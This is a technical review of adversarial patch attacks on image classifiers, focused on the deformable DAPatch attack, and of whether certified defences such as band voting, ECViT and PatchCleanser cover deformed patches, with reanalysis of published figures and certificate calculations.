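The white-patch results show how well an attack can work when the attacker can adjust only the outline. An actual attacker would also optimise the texture, so it is more useful in practice to know how much the outline adds to an optimised texture. Each cell in the table gives the highest success rate among the five fixed-shape attacks, then the rate for DAPatch. The figures come from the fuller tables in Chen and colleagues' appendix.

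| Network | 0.5% limit | 1% limit | 2% limit | 3% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 78.5 → 78.6% | 95.1 → 95.6% | 99.0 → 99.1% | 99.5 → 99.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 44.8 → 52.2% | 74.4 → 78.8% | 91.3 → 93.1% | 97.8 → 97.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 49.6 → 55.5% | 79.8 → 83.2% | 94.6 → 96.4% | 98.6 → 99.0% |
| MobileNet V2 | 58.0 → 65.8% | 86.7 → 88.9% | 97.2 → 97.6% | 99.3 → 99.4% |
| EfficientNet-b7 | 43.3 → 45.7% | 69.2 → 71.1% | 89.5 → 89.6% | 95.9 → 95.9% |
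| ViT-B/16 | 47.0 → 56.9% | 77.2 → 80.9% | 93.5 → 95.0% | 98.3 → 98.3% |
| Swin-B | 37.2 → 39.7% | 77.7 → 79.6% | 96.6 → 97.1% | 99.4 → 99.5% |

The average gain over the seven networks falls from 5.1 points at the 0.5% limit to 2.6, 0.9 and finally 0.1. With 1,000 images, gains such as the 9.9 points on ViT-B/16 are too large to be chance. A two-point gain on one network could easily be chance, but a real effect is likely because the results at the smaller sizes consistently point the same way.

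Part of the decline is a ceiling effect, because a 3% patch of any shape succeeds on nearly every image. On ResNet-152, the best fixed shape fails on 55.2% of images at the 0.5% limit and on 8.7% at the 2% limit. DAPatch reduces these failures by 13% and 21%, so its relative advantage does not shrink until the 3% limit.

At the larger sizes, the fixed-shape attacks may also have been weaker than they could have been. Xiang and colleagues had reached 99.9% on ResNet-50 with patches of 3%. The two tests used different networks and images, but optimising a square patch more strongly might help as much at these sizes as changing its shape. DAPatch's small lead at the 2% limit also depends on its carefully chosen edge sharpness.

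On traffic signs, DAPatch improves little on the best fixed shape. At the 3% limit, it fools ResNet-152 on 61.5% of signs, compared with 60.4% for the best fixed shape. Both rates are far below 100%, so a ceiling cannot explain the small gain. The gain is at most 1.8 points across the three networks tested and all sizes up to 5%. With 500 images, differences this small could be due to chance.

Ten of DAPatch's fifteen traffic-sign results also cannot come from one run on 500 images, because each image counts for 0.2 percentage points and these results are not multiples of 0.2. For example, 27.1% would be 135.5 images. All the GAP and LaVAN results are multiples of 0.2. Chen and colleagues may have averaged several runs for DAPatch, but they do not mention this.

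Using three anchors instead of one also makes little difference at the other area limits, where the success rate on ImageNet changes by between −0.7 and +3.5 points. The largest gain is on ResNet-152 at the 1% limit, where the rate rises from 78.8% to 82.3%.

### Targeted attacks

Targeted attacks need larger patches, so shape can still matter at sizes where untargeted attacks already succeed almost every time. On ResNet-152, with the lowest-scoring class as the target, DAPatch succeeds 9.1% of the time at the 1% limit, compared with 8.9% for the best fixed shape. The gap widens to 4.3 points at the 5% limit (78.1% compared with 73.8%) and nearly closes at 10%.

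The gain varies widely between networks. On Swin-B, DAPatch reaches 38.2% at the 1% limit, compared with 29.6% for the best fixed shape. On DenseNet-161, the largest gain is 6.1 points, at the 3% limit. On ViT-B/16, where shape helped most in the untargeted test, the gain is 1.7 points at 1% and at most 0.4 points at larger sizes. Evidently, a shape that helps an untargeted attack does not always help a targeted one much.

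Chen and colleagues did not try targeted attacks with white patches, but the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that these would do poorly. Their coloured rectangles made ResNet-50 output the target class for only 25.9% of images, even with 18.5% of the picture covered on average. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a plain patch removes information but adds none that favours the target class. When they used textures typical of that class, the attack succeeded on 97.6% of images with 7.8% of the picture covered.

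### Does it matter which cues a network uses?

Chen and colleagues connect their results to a wider debate about whether networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images that gave one object the texture of another, such as a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people classified them by shape.

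Later evidence weakens the claim that these networks depend mainly on texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the combined images also had the texture pasted across the background, which gave it more space than the shape. The texture often contained recognisable pieces of outline too. People had answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape.

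Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. With the texture smoothed away, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy. It kept 83% after they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys an object's overall shape. With a 6×6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, the network kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The network seems to rely heavily on small pieces of shape. This might help explain why a jagged white outline can confuse a network, although the experiments did not include adversarial patches.

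Chen and colleagues predicted that networks trained to rely on shape would be especially vulnerable to DAPatch, and that networks trained to use both cues would resist it better. They tested both kinds, along with adversarially trained networks, which are trained to withstand small changes to every pixel. The table gives results at the 0.5% limit. The last column shows the share of initially correct answers that DAPatch changed, assuming it never corrected a wrong one.

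| Network and training | Error before attack | Best fixed shape | DAPatch | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, ordinary | 0% | 44.8% | 52.2% | 52% |
| ResNet-50, images with altered textures only | 20.3% | 70.4% | 74.1% | 68% |
| ResNet-50, altered and ordinary images | 3.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 46% |
| The same, then ordinary images again | 2.1% | 44.3% | 44.3% | 43% |
| ResNet-50, both cues | 2.3% | 44.0% | 46.6% | 45% |
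| ResNet-152, both cues | 2.1% | 34.1% | 37.4% | 36% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial | 36.8% | 61.0% | 62.5% | 41% |
| ResNet-152, adversarial with denoising | 30.1% | 61.7% | 62.3% | 46% |
| ResNeXt-101, adversarial with denoising | 20.5% | 51.2% | 52.9% | 41% |
| Fast adversarial training | 33.4% | 50.6% | 51.3% | 27% |

The network trained only on images with altered textures, and so on shape, is indeed the most vulnerable. DAPatch raises its error by 53.8 points (Chen and colleagues' text gives 54.8, which does not match their table), compared with 44.3 for the ResNet-50 trained on both shape and texture. The gap is similar for the best fixed shapes, which raise the two networks' errors by 50.1 and 41.7 points. The shape-trained network is therefore more vulnerable to patches in general, and the results give little reason to attribute its extra vulnerability to the deformed outline.

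Chen and colleagues also conclude that networks trained on both cues are about as vulnerable as normal ones. That is roughly true for large patches, but at the 0.5% limit, DAPatch fools the ordinary ResNet-152 on 52.2% of images, compared with 37.4% for the version trained on both cues. Training on both cues seems to offer some protection against very small patches, whatever their shape.

Yang and colleagues had made the opposite prediction, that a network trained to ignore texture should resist their textured patches. Instead, its accuracy fell from 73.7% to 0.5% with patches that covered about as much of the image as those used on a normal network. Neither experiment showed that a network's preferred cue predicts which kind of patch will fool it.

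Adversarial training offers no real protection against the smallest patches. The adversarially trained networks lose a smaller share of their correct answers, but they make so many errors before the attack that 37% to 49% of their answers are right after it, compared with 48% for the ordinary ResNet-152. Chen and colleagues say that DAPatch always does better than the fixed shapes on these networks, but in their table a circular GAP patch reaches 70.5% at the 1% limit on ResNeXt-101, while DAPatch reaches 68.9%.

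### Attacks on defended classifiers

Chen and colleagues attacked four patch defences using patches limited to 2% of the image area. For gradient smoothing and watermarking, they included the defence in the attack in the same way as Chiang and colleagues.

| Defence and network | Error before attack | Best fixed shape | DAPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient smoothing, ResNet-152 | 3.7% | 51.4% | 53.9% |
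| Gradient smoothing, ViT-B | 3.0% | 57.5% | 58.1% |
| Watermarking, ResNet-152 | 10.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |
| Watermarking, ViT-B | 10.3% | 69.5% | 69.8% |
| PatchGuard, BagNet-17 | 24.8% | 31.3% | 32.7% |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 7.8% | 13.3% | 13.4% |

DAPatch comes out ahead in every row, but by at most 2.5 points. On derandomized smoothing, the difference is one image in 1,000.

All of these attacks may be far from the worst case. With gradient smoothing, the ResNet-152 still classifies 46% of images correctly under DAPatch, compared with 14% in Chiang and colleagues' test with fixed squares of about the same relative size. For watermarking, the figures are 31% and 13%. The set-ups differ, so the gaps have no single explanation, but they are much larger than any improvement DAPatch got from changing the patch's shape. These results are therefore poor evidence of how well either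 defence withstands deformed patches.

Derandomized smoothing is also difficult to attack with gradients, because under Levine and Feizi's voting threshold a slight change to a pixel usually changes no votes. The vote count therefore gives the attacker no useful gradient, much like a patch with a hard edge. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they dealt with this. The success rate of 13.4% might be low either because the defence is robust or because the attack had no useful gradient to follow.

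The classifier attacked here also had a surprisingly low error before the attack, at 7.8%, compared with 55.4% for Levine and Feizi's ImageNet classifier. The easy images must explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues may also have used the stronger ResNet-50 that they had retrained for their ECViT paper, but they give no details.

The DAPatch experiments include no attack on a certified defence built on a transformer. The paper cites ECViT in its overview of earlier work, but tests ViT-B only undefended or with the two empirical defences. There is therefore no measurement of how ECViT performs against DAPatch, which the same group published a few months after ECViT.

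### Printed patches

For the physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed objects from ten ImageNet classes, such as an envelope and a ruler, in five placements each. For each of the 50 photographs, they made a patch covering at most 5% of the image, printed it, put it next to the object and took another picture. An extra term in the loss penalised abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, which are hard to reproduce in print.

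| Patch and conditions | Misclassified, out of 50 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| No patch | 8 | 16% |
| DAPatch, facing the camera | 30 | 60% |
| DAPatch, −30° | 20 | 40% |
| DAPatch, +30° | 22 | 44% |
| PS-GAN, facing the camera | 22 | 44% |
| GAP, facing the camera | 17 | 34% |
| White DAPatch | 15 | 30% |

These results are for medium lighting, though Chen and colleagues do not give the conditions for the white patch. Lighting made little difference to the textured DAPatch, which succeeded 28 times in low light and 30 times in bright light.

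With only 50 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for DAPatch's 60% runs from about 46% to 72%. If the photographs were independent, a gap as large as the one between DAPatch and GAP would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so DAPatch is probably better than GAP under these conditions. A gap as large as the one between DAPatch and PS-GAN would arise by chance about one time in six. So would the seven additional errors with the white patch compared with no patch, which makes them weak evidence that shape alone works in print. The uncertainty may be larger than these figures suggest, because attacks on the five photographs from one class may tend to succeed or fail together.

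Chen and colleagues attribute the lower success at an angle to the change in the patch's apparent shape. That is plausible, but tilting the patch also distorts its texture. Because they did not test GAP or PS-GAN at an angle, the experiment does not show whether tilting weakens a deformed patch more than a square or circular one, or whether the deformed patch would still have a higher success rate.

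## Whether a certificate for square patches covers a deformed one

The certificate covers a deformed patch if the patch fits inside a square of the certified size. With ECViT's band voting, the patch can be as tall as the image, provided it is no wider than that square. The certificate does not cover a wider patch, although an attack with one may still fail.

Neither of the 2022 papers works out whether a certificate for square patches covers a deformed one. Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations from published formulas and measurements, for images of 224×224 pixels.

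### Shapes that fit inside the square

A certificate for a 32×32 patch holds whatever values the attacker gives the pixels in the square, including their original values. It therefore covers a star-shaped patch that fits inside the square, because the attacker is changing the pixels in the star and leaving the rest as they were. Chiang and colleagues pointed this out in 2020, two years before DAPatch. The argument also covers patches with holes, patches in several pieces and the blended pixels along DAPatch's soft edge, as long as everything fits inside one 32×32 square.

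Deforming a patch therefore doesn't help the attacker in the worst case, as long as the patch stays within the certified square. This is consistent with the DAPatch experiments, which compared patches of about the same area. A certificate covers patches that fit inside a square of a given size, and a patch with 2% of the image's area can easily extend beyond a square of that area.

Chen and colleagues list their circular patches at the 2% limit as covering 2.010% of the image, or 1,009 pixels, which is exactly the number in a circle of radius 18 centred on a pixel. This circle is 37 pixels wide, so the certificate for a 32×32 square doesn't cover it in general, even though the circle has slightly less area. Tilting a patch has a similar effect, because the certified square is aligned with the pixel grid. A 32-pixel square turned by 45° is about 45 pixels wide.

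### Vertical bands and the width of the patch

With vertical bands, the shape matters only through its width W. A patch touches at most

Δ = W + b − 1

bands of width b, and as before the winning class needs a lead of more than 2Δ votes. Levine and Feizi state their theorem for an m×m patch, but the proof uses only the columns that the patch occupies. Every band runs the full height of the image, so adding patch pixels to a column that already contains some doesn't affect any more bands.

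A patch 32 pixels wide and 224 tall covers 14% of the image, seven times as much as a 32×32 square, but touches the same number of bands. The 41.70% of ImageNet images that ECViT-B certifies against the square are therefore also safe against this strip, so the guarantee for tall patches is stronger than Chen and colleagues claim.

The certificate is weaker for flat patches. With b = 19 and one vote per band, even a unanimous vote gives a lead of 224, which exceeds 2(W + 18) only if W is at most 93. A patch 94 pixels wide touches 112 bands, exactly half of them, so an attacker can force a tie. The finer count that Metzen and Yatsura use doesn't change this limit. The one exception is Levine and Feizi's rule for ties, which would still certify a unanimous vote at W = 94 if the winner were the first class in the list.

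A strip 94 pixels wide and 10 tall rules out a certificate, although it covers only 1.9% of the image, less than the 32×32 square. A line of the same width and one pixel high also rules one out, and it covers only 0.2%. Narrower bands help only a little, since the limit on patch width is 111 pixels even at b = 1. With ECViT's bands of width 37, it is 75. Vertical bands therefore cannot certify any image against every possible patch with 2% of its area, so the threat model has to limit the patch's width too.

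These counts assume a patch in one piece, whose columns form an unbroken run. Separate pieces can touch more bands for the same area. Four 16×16 squares have the same total area as one 32×32 square, but if they are far enough apart, they touch 136 bands of width 19 instead of 50.

### How far DAPatch outlines spread

The white-patch experiment gives some idea of how large deformed patches become. A square that contains a patch also contains the patch's convex hull, so the square's area must be at least the hull area, which Chen and colleagues measured.

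On ResNet-152, white patches with a 2% area limit covered 1.618% of the image on average, but their hulls covered 4.110%, or about 2,060 pixels. A 32×32 square has only 1,024 pixels, so a patch with a hull of average size cannot fit inside one. It needs a square at least 46 pixels wide.

The same is true at the other area limits. The table compares the fixed square used in the attack tests with a square that has the same area as the average hull:

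| Area limit | Side of the fixed square | Side for the hull, ResNet-152 | Side for the hull, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 16 pixels | 21.0 pixels | 19.0 pixels |
| 1% | 22 pixels | 32.5 pixels | 30.7 pixels |
| 2% | 32 pixels | 45.4 pixels | 42.8 pixels |
| 3% | 39 pixels | 53.7 pixels | 50.8 pixels |
| 5% | 50 pixels | 64.4 pixels | 61.9 pixels |

The squares needed in practice are probably larger, since a hull fills the square around it only if the hull is square. A round hull with an area of 2,060 pixels would need a square about 51 pixels wide.

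These measurements are averages, so some patches may still fit inside the fixed square, but they cannot all fit because the average hull is larger than the square. The measurements also cover only white patches. Textured patches may have shallower notches and smaller hulls, because they don't depend on the outline alone to fool the network.

Whether a vertical-band certificate covers a patch depends on the patch's width, which can't be determined from the area of its hull alone. A patch with a hull of 2,060 pixels could be 32 pixels wide if it were at least 65 tall, and the certificate would then cover it. DAPatch starts from a circle and treats all directions alike, so nothing in its design favours such tall shapes. Many of its patches are probably wider than 32 pixels, but Chen and colleagues don't report the widths needed to tell how many.

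### Losing the guarantee is not the same as losing the image

If a patch is wider than the certified width, the proof no longer rules out a successful attack. Such an attack may still not exist, because the proof assumes that the attacker can make every band the patch touches vote for the same rival class, and a real patch may achieve far less.

Stretching the patch also has a disadvantage for the attacker. Every pixel appears in exactly b bands, so a wider patch of the same area spreads the same number of visible pixels over more bands. A band of width 19 whose columns all cross a 32×32 square contains 608 of the attacker's pixels, or 14% of the band. With the 94×10 strip, it contains 190, or 4.5%. The strip reaches more than twice as many bands but gives the attacker far fewer pixels in each, and only experiments can show which shape does more damage.

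Such an experiment needs gradients, which a count of yes-or-no votes doesn't provide. Levine and Feizi attacked their own defence with square patches on 500 CIFAR-10 images. To get gradients, they replaced each band's votes with its softmax scores, the probabilities from which the votes are derived, and ran 150 steps from each of 80 random starting points. The same substitution should give DAPatch gradients for its ray lengths. An attacker who knew the defence used vertical bands could then start from a flat ellipse instead of a circle.

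### Certifying a larger width

The simplest remedy is to put a larger W into the formula. This requires no retraining, and the vote already determines the widest patch that each image can withstand. If the winner leads by L votes, the certificate holds for every whole number W below

L/2 − b + 1

With b = 19, a lead of 102 is enough for patches up to 32 pixels wide, and a lead of 150 is enough for patches up to 56. An image with a lead of 150 would therefore be safe against a deformed patch 46 pixels wide, even if it was only reported as passing the test at 32.

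The price is that fewer images qualify. Across the four patch sizes for which Chen and colleagues give ECViT-B's results, from 23 to about 71 pixels wide, certified accuracy falls steadily by about 0.63 points per pixel, assuming that all four figures are for bands of width 37. This makes it easy to estimate the values in between:

| Patch to be covered | Width | Certified accuracy of ECViT-B |
|---|---|---|
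| 32×32 square | 32 pixels | 41.7% (reported) |
| Circle of nearly the same area | 37 pixels | about 38.5% |
| Smallest square for an average hull on ResNet-152 | 46 pixels | about 33% |
| Round hull of the same average area | 51 pixels | about 30% |

ECViT-B would thus lose roughly 9 to 12 points by covering typical deformed white patches. Because an attacker can choose the shape, the defender would also have to cover unusually wide ones.

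### Square blocks

A vote over square blocks treats width and height alike. A rectangular patch W pixels wide and H tall touches at most

Δ = (W + b − 1)(H + b − 1)

blocks of side b. Each factor stops growing at 224, the number of possible starting positions in that direction. The table shows the share of votes that different patches can reach, using vertical or horizontal bands of width 19 or blocks of side 75, a size that Salman and colleagues tested. A certificate is possible only if the share is below 50%.

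| Patch (width × height) | Share of image | Vertical bands | Horizontal bands | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 2.0% | 22% | 22% | 22% |
| 46×46 | 4.2% | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 32×224 | 14.3% | 22% | 100% | 47% |
| 94×10 | 1.9% | 50% | 12.5% | 28% |
| 224×1 | 0.4% | 100% | 8% | 33% |
| Diagonal line from corner to corner | 0.4% | 100% | 100% | 67% |

Blocks make it possible to certify against flat strips that defeat vertical bands, because no rectangle with at most 2% of the image's area can touch more than about 36% of the blocks. But a thin diagonal line touches two thirds of them, so blocks of this size cannot certify against every shape with that area either. Against a roughly square patch, such as the 46×46 one, blocks lose at least as large a share of the votes as bands do.

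Block voting covers more shapes, but its certified accuracy against ordinary squares is lower. Covering the 94×10 strip would reduce certified accuracy further, because the required lead would rise from about 45% of the votes to about 56%.

Lin, Sheikholeslami and colleagues already considered changes in the patch's shape in 2021. Their defence, described in *Certified robustness against adversarial patch attacks via randomized cropping*, takes a majority vote over random crops of the image. They report that it is particularly effective when the patch undergoes affine transformations, such as rotation, stretching and shearing. According to Salman and colleagues, it performs about as well as Levine and Feizi's defence but gives better guarantees under the worst such transformations.

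One possible reason is that rotating a square patch increases the number of votes it can affect by a larger proportion for vertical bands than for blocks. If a 32-pixel square turns by 45°, the number of bands it touches rises by 26%, from 50 to about 63, while the number of 75×75 blocks it touches rises by only 17%, from 11,236 to about 13,200. Crops resemble blocks in this respect, since a crop misses the patch if it is far enough away horizontally or vertically.

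However, rotation and stretching are a much more limited threat than DAPatch, because an affine transformation turns a square into a parallelogram and cannot add notches or arms.

### Combining vertical and horizontal bands

A flat strip that touches half of the vertical bands touches only a few horizontal ones. A classifier can use this by taking separate votes over the vertical and horizontal bands, accepting a label only if both votes agree and raising an alarm otherwise.

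Suppose that both votes choose the right class on the clean image, and that the vertical vote is certified for patches up to 32 pixels wide and the horizontal vote for patches up to 32 pixels tall. Any patch within at least one of these limits leaves at least one vote unchanged, so the two votes cannot agree on a wrong class. This covers the 32×224 strip, the 94×10 strip and a line across the whole image.

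The combination proves only that the attacker cannot cause an unnoticed error. If the votes disagree, there is no way to tell which is correct, so an attacker may be able to make the classifier abstain. Some clean images would also cause false alarms. A patch more than 32 pixels in both width and height, as many DAPatch shapes may be, could still change both votes.

The other way is to count all 448 bands in a single vote. A rectangle then touches at most

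Δ = (W + b − 1) + (H + b − 1)

of them, with each term again limited to 224. If the winner leads by more than 2Δ, the classifier keeps giving the right answer under attack, without needing an alarm. At b = 19, this is possible for any patch whose width and height add up to at most 187 pixels. The 94×10 strip touches 140 bands, or 31%, so an image can be certified against it if the lead is large enough. The full-height strip now touches 274, or 61%, so the single vote loses a guarantee that vertical bands alone provide.

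Both versions need twice as many passes through the network, and horizontal bands may be less informative than vertical ones. With 5×5 patches on MNIST, Levine and Feizi certified 45.32% of digits using rows and 53.22% using columns. Results could differ for photographs, so this doesn't show how much accuracy a combined vote would lose on ImageNet.

### Computing the certificate for the shape itself

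Interval bounds don't need bands or a containing square. The method can let any chosen set of pixels vary from 0 to 1 and check whether the right class still wins. Chiang and colleagues used this to test how well networks trained against squares withstand other shapes with about the same number of pixels. For each shape, they recomputed the certificate at every position:

| Dataset and patch size | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
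|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 16 pixels | 69.4% | 55.4% | 46.7% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| MNIST, 25 pixels | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 16 pixels | 36.9% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 35.7% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 25 pixels | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |

The rectangle column gives the worst result among several combinations of width and length, some with slightly more pixels than the square. Counting the tests with 4-pixel patches, five of the eleven comparisons on MNIST show a loss of more than 5%, and the loss for the 25-pixel line is 27 points. Chiang and colleagues are generous when they call the transfer between shapes surprisingly good and say that most MNIST losses are no more than 5%.

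The CIFAR-10 results are more encouraging. Certified accuracy is only 1.3 points lower against a 25-pixel line than against a 5×5 square, although the line is too long to fit inside the square. Column voting could not certify any image against a horizontal line of that length, because the line would touch 28 of the 32 bands of width 4.

This approach requires a list of shapes to check. The Minority Reports defence by McCoyd and colleagues, which hides one part of the image at a time and looks for suspicious disagreement among the resulting predictions, has a similar requirement. They assume a square patch for simplicity and say the method can handle other shapes if the defender knows them in advance. The defender can't know DAPatch's shapes in advance because the attack computes a new outline for every image. Even if each of the 36 rays had only ten possible lengths, there would be 10³⁶ outlines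 to check.

### Counting pixels instead of shapes

A certificate can avoid the problem of unknown shapes by limiting only the number of changed pixels, k, wherever they are. Chiang and colleagues adapted interval bounds to this threat model by changing the first layer of the calculation. Changing one pixel by at most 1 can change a unit's output by at most the absolute value of that pixel's weight. The output therefore stays within

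clean output ± the sum of the k largest absolute weights

The remaining layers work as before. The result covers every shape with up to k pixels, including scattered ones, but the bounds are loose because each unit's bound can come from a different set of k pixels.

On MNIST, the method certified 90.8% of images against any four changed pixels, almost as many as the 91.5% for a 2×2 square. Against any ten pixels, it certified 86.8%. On CIFAR-10, it certified 31.2% against four pixels and 25.6% against ten. These results come from a small fully connected network. With a convolutional one, certified accuracy against ten pixels on CIFAR-10 fell to 13.8%.

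Levine and Feizi's older defence, which classifies an image from randomly chosen pixels, also covers patches of any shape. In the comparison by Chiang and colleagues, it certified 45.0% of CIFAR-10 images against ten changed pixels. It certified 13.3% against 5×5 patches, and that figure applies to any 25 pixels.

This freedom becomes very hard to provide on larger images. A patch covering 2% of a 224×224 photograph has about 1,000 pixels. The older defence can certify an image only if a random selection of visible pixels misses the patch more than half the time, so the network would have to recognise the photograph from at most 34 of its 50,176 pixels.

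## 2022 to 2026: defences that mask the patch out

Band voting hides at least five sixths of the image in every copy, which greatly reduces its accuracy. Another family of defences hides only a region somewhat larger than the patch and gives the network the rest. If the defence tries enough regions, one of them must contain the whole patch, and the network then receives none of the attacker's pixels. The difficulty is working out which of the resulting answers to trust.

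*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) solved this with a second round of masks. The paper was public two months before the smoothed vision transformers paper but only appeared at USENIX Security in 2022. With a ViT-B network, PatchCleanser labels 83.9% of ImageNet images correctly and certifies 62.1% against a patch covering 2% of the image. ECViT, which Chen and colleagues published in between, labels 78.58% correctly and certifies 41.70%.

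### Two rounds of masking

PatchCleanser uses a fixed set of masks, which must meet one condition: wherever the patch lies, at least one mask has to cover all of it. Suppose the masks are m pixels wide and start s pixels apart. A patch of width p that sticks out of the first mask on the right starts no earlier than column m − p + 2. The second mask starts at column s + 1, so it catches this patch if

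m ≥ p + s − 1

The same rule applies vertically. For a 32×32 patch in a 224×224 image, six mask positions in each direction give s = 33 and m = 64, so the defence uses 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. Fewer masks would save time, but each would have to be larger.

To classify an image, the defence

1. applies each mask separately and returns the label if all the predictions agree;
2. otherwise takes each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one, and adds every mask in the set to it as a second mask;
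3. returns that mask's label if all its two-mask predictions agree with it, and discards it if they don't;
4. returns the most common label from the first round if no mask passes this test.

As an example, suppose the picture is a strip of ten pixels and the patch is two pixels wide. Mask A covers pixels 1 to 4, B covers 4 to 7 and C covers 7 to 10, so wherever the patch is, one mask covers all of it. The clean picture shows a dog, and the network classifies it as "dog" under each single mask (A, B and C) and each pair of masks (AB, AC and BC).

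The attacker now changes pixels 5 and 6, which only B hides. The prediction under B is still "dog", but the attacker may control the predictions under A and C. If both become "cat", "cat" leads two to one, and the defence examines B. B keeps the patch hidden whichever second mask the defence adds, so all the predictions are "dog" and the defence returns "dog".

If the attacker changes only the prediction under mask C, to "cat", then "dog" is the most common label and the defence examines C. Adding mask B hides the patch and produces "dog", which contradicts "cat", so the defence discards C and returns "dog".

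### Why agreement on all pairs is enough

The certificate requires the network to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. The proof then rules out each way in which the defence could return a wrong label:

- The first-round predictions cannot all be wrong, because at least one mask hides the patch and gives the right label.
- A mask with a wrong label cannot pass the second round. One of the second masks hides the patch, and the resulting picture is identical to the clean picture under the same two masks, for which the network is known to be right.
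- The defence cannot fall back on a wrong majority. If the majority were wrong, the mask that hides the patch would disagree with it, pass the second round and have its label returned.

This argument doesn't depend on the network or on how the attacker makes the patch. The order of the two masks doesn't matter, so 36 masks give 666 different masked images to check. One wrong prediction among them loses the certificate, while a band vote can tolerate many wrong bands.

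PatchCleanser gives its network a much easier task than the smoothed transformers face, even though the requirement sounds harder to satisfy. Two 64×64 masks leave about 84% or more of the picture visible, while a 37-pixel band shows only about 17%. PatchCleanser also started from a better network, with 84.8% accuracy before any defence compared with 81.8%, but that three-point difference can explain only a small part of its lead of about 20 points over ECViT in certified accuracy.

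The defence checks all 666 images only when certifying. For an unattacked image, the first 36 passes usually give the same prediction, and the defence stops there. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, it averaged 672 milliseconds per image on one GPU. With the fewest masks they tried, the average fell to 79 milliseconds, but certified accuracy dropped from 62.2% to 44.3% on the 5,000 test images. Clean accuracy dropped by only about one percentage point.

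### When a deformed patch sticks out of the mask

As with band voting, the certificate covers a deformed patch that fits inside the assumed 32×32 square. A wider or taller patch may not fit inside any mask, in which case the proof fails at its first step.

The masks are 64 pixels wide, so one of them can still cover a larger patch by chance. A 46×46 square is about the smallest that could hold an average white DAPatch at the 2% limit. A patch of that size fits inside one of the 36 masks at about 41% of its possible positions. This doesn't extend the guarantee to such patches, because the attacker can choose one of the other positions.

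ECViT's certificate covers a strip 32 pixels wide that runs from the top of the image to the bottom, but such a strip is too tall for any 64×64 mask to contain. PatchCleanser therefore doesn't simply extend the guarantee that band voting already gives.

The defender can build the masks for a larger square instead. PatchCleanser certifies 59.0% of images against a 39×39 patch, 46.1% against a 64×64 patch and 20.5% against a 112×112 patch, which covers a quarter of the picture. Linear interpolation between the first two gives roughly 55% for a 46×46 patch, compared with about 33% for ECViT. Enlarging the masks to cover a typical deformed white patch would therefore lower PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by about seven percentage points.

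Xiang and colleagues also tested a threat model in which the attacker may use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image. They made masks for six rectangles, from 5×224 to 224×5 pixels, chosen so that every permitted rectangle fits inside at least one of them. On 500 ImageNet images, the defence certified 49.8%, compared with 68.2% when the attacker could use only a square.

Even that guarantee does not cover most deformed patches of the same area. On ResNet-152, white DAPatch outlines at the 1% limit have an average convex hull of about 1,056 pixels, so a rectangle enclosing such a patch has at least that area. Only two of the six rectangles are large enough. Both are strips five pixels wide, and a DAPatch outline that starts as a circle is very unlikely to become that thin.

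The proof doesn't require rectangular masks, but the defender can't know DAPatch's outlines in advance. Xiang and colleagues list as a limitation that the defender must estimate the patch's shape and size beforehand, and they say that an underestimate undermines the robustness.

### Raising an alarm instead of recovering the label

PatchCleanser provides certified recovery, which means that the classifier still returns the right label under attack. Certified detection is a weaker guarantee that an attack cannot produce a wrong label without raising an alarm. One round of masking is enough for detection. If every one-mask prediction is right on the clean image, at least one will still be right under attack, so the predictions cannot all agree on a wrong label.

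The Minority Reports defence by McCoyd and colleagues works this way. Xiang and colleagues ran it with the same masks as PatchCleanser and certified up to 74.3% of ImageNet images against a patch covering 2% of the image, 12 points more than PatchCleanser's recovery figure. At that setting, false alarms reduced its clean accuracy somewhat. When they adjusted it to match PatchCleanser's clean accuracy of about 84%, the two defences had about the same certified accuracy, roughly 60%.

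A detection defence's alarm is useful only if something else can take over, so an attacker who can keep setting it off is a serious problem for a driverless car. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) points out that detection defences have to use their fallback often.

*VIP* (Li, Zhang and Xie, 2022) handles both detection and recovery with a masked autoencoder, a vision transformer trained to reconstruct pictures with many tiles missing. ECViT's training follows a similar idea, but VIP's network learns to handle missing tiles during its general pre-training, so it can classify partly hidden pictures for detection without further training.

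For recovery, *ViP* takes a vote over copies of the image with many tiles removed. Like band voting, it certifies the image if the winning class has a large enough lead. Li and colleagues report that certified recovery on ImageNet improved by about 2% at all the patch sizes they tested, and certified detection by up to about 16%. The larger gain for detection makes sense, since the network only has to handle a small missing region.

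Both guarantees depend on the area the patch covers. Detection requires at least one masked copy of the image to hide the entire patch, and recovery requires a limit on how many copies the patch can affect. A deformed patch that stays within the assumed region affects neither guarantee, but one that extends beyond it can break both.

### Two patches

Li and colleagues were also the first to study certified detection when the attacker may use two separate patches. A single mask can't hide both patches if they are far apart. With masks like PatchCleanser's, the defence has to try pairs of masks for detection and, as Zhou and colleagues note, combinations of four for certified recovery. With 36 masks, that means checking 666 different sets for detection and 66,711 for recovery.

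Accuracy also suffers because the network has to recognise a picture with four areas masked out. Xiang and colleagues tested recovery on 500 ImageNet images and certified 45.8% against two squares each covering 1% of the image, compared with 63.2% against one square covering 2%. An attacker with a fixed number of pixels can therefore weaken this kind of guarantee considerably by splitting the patch.

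### Certifying a picture that already contains a patch

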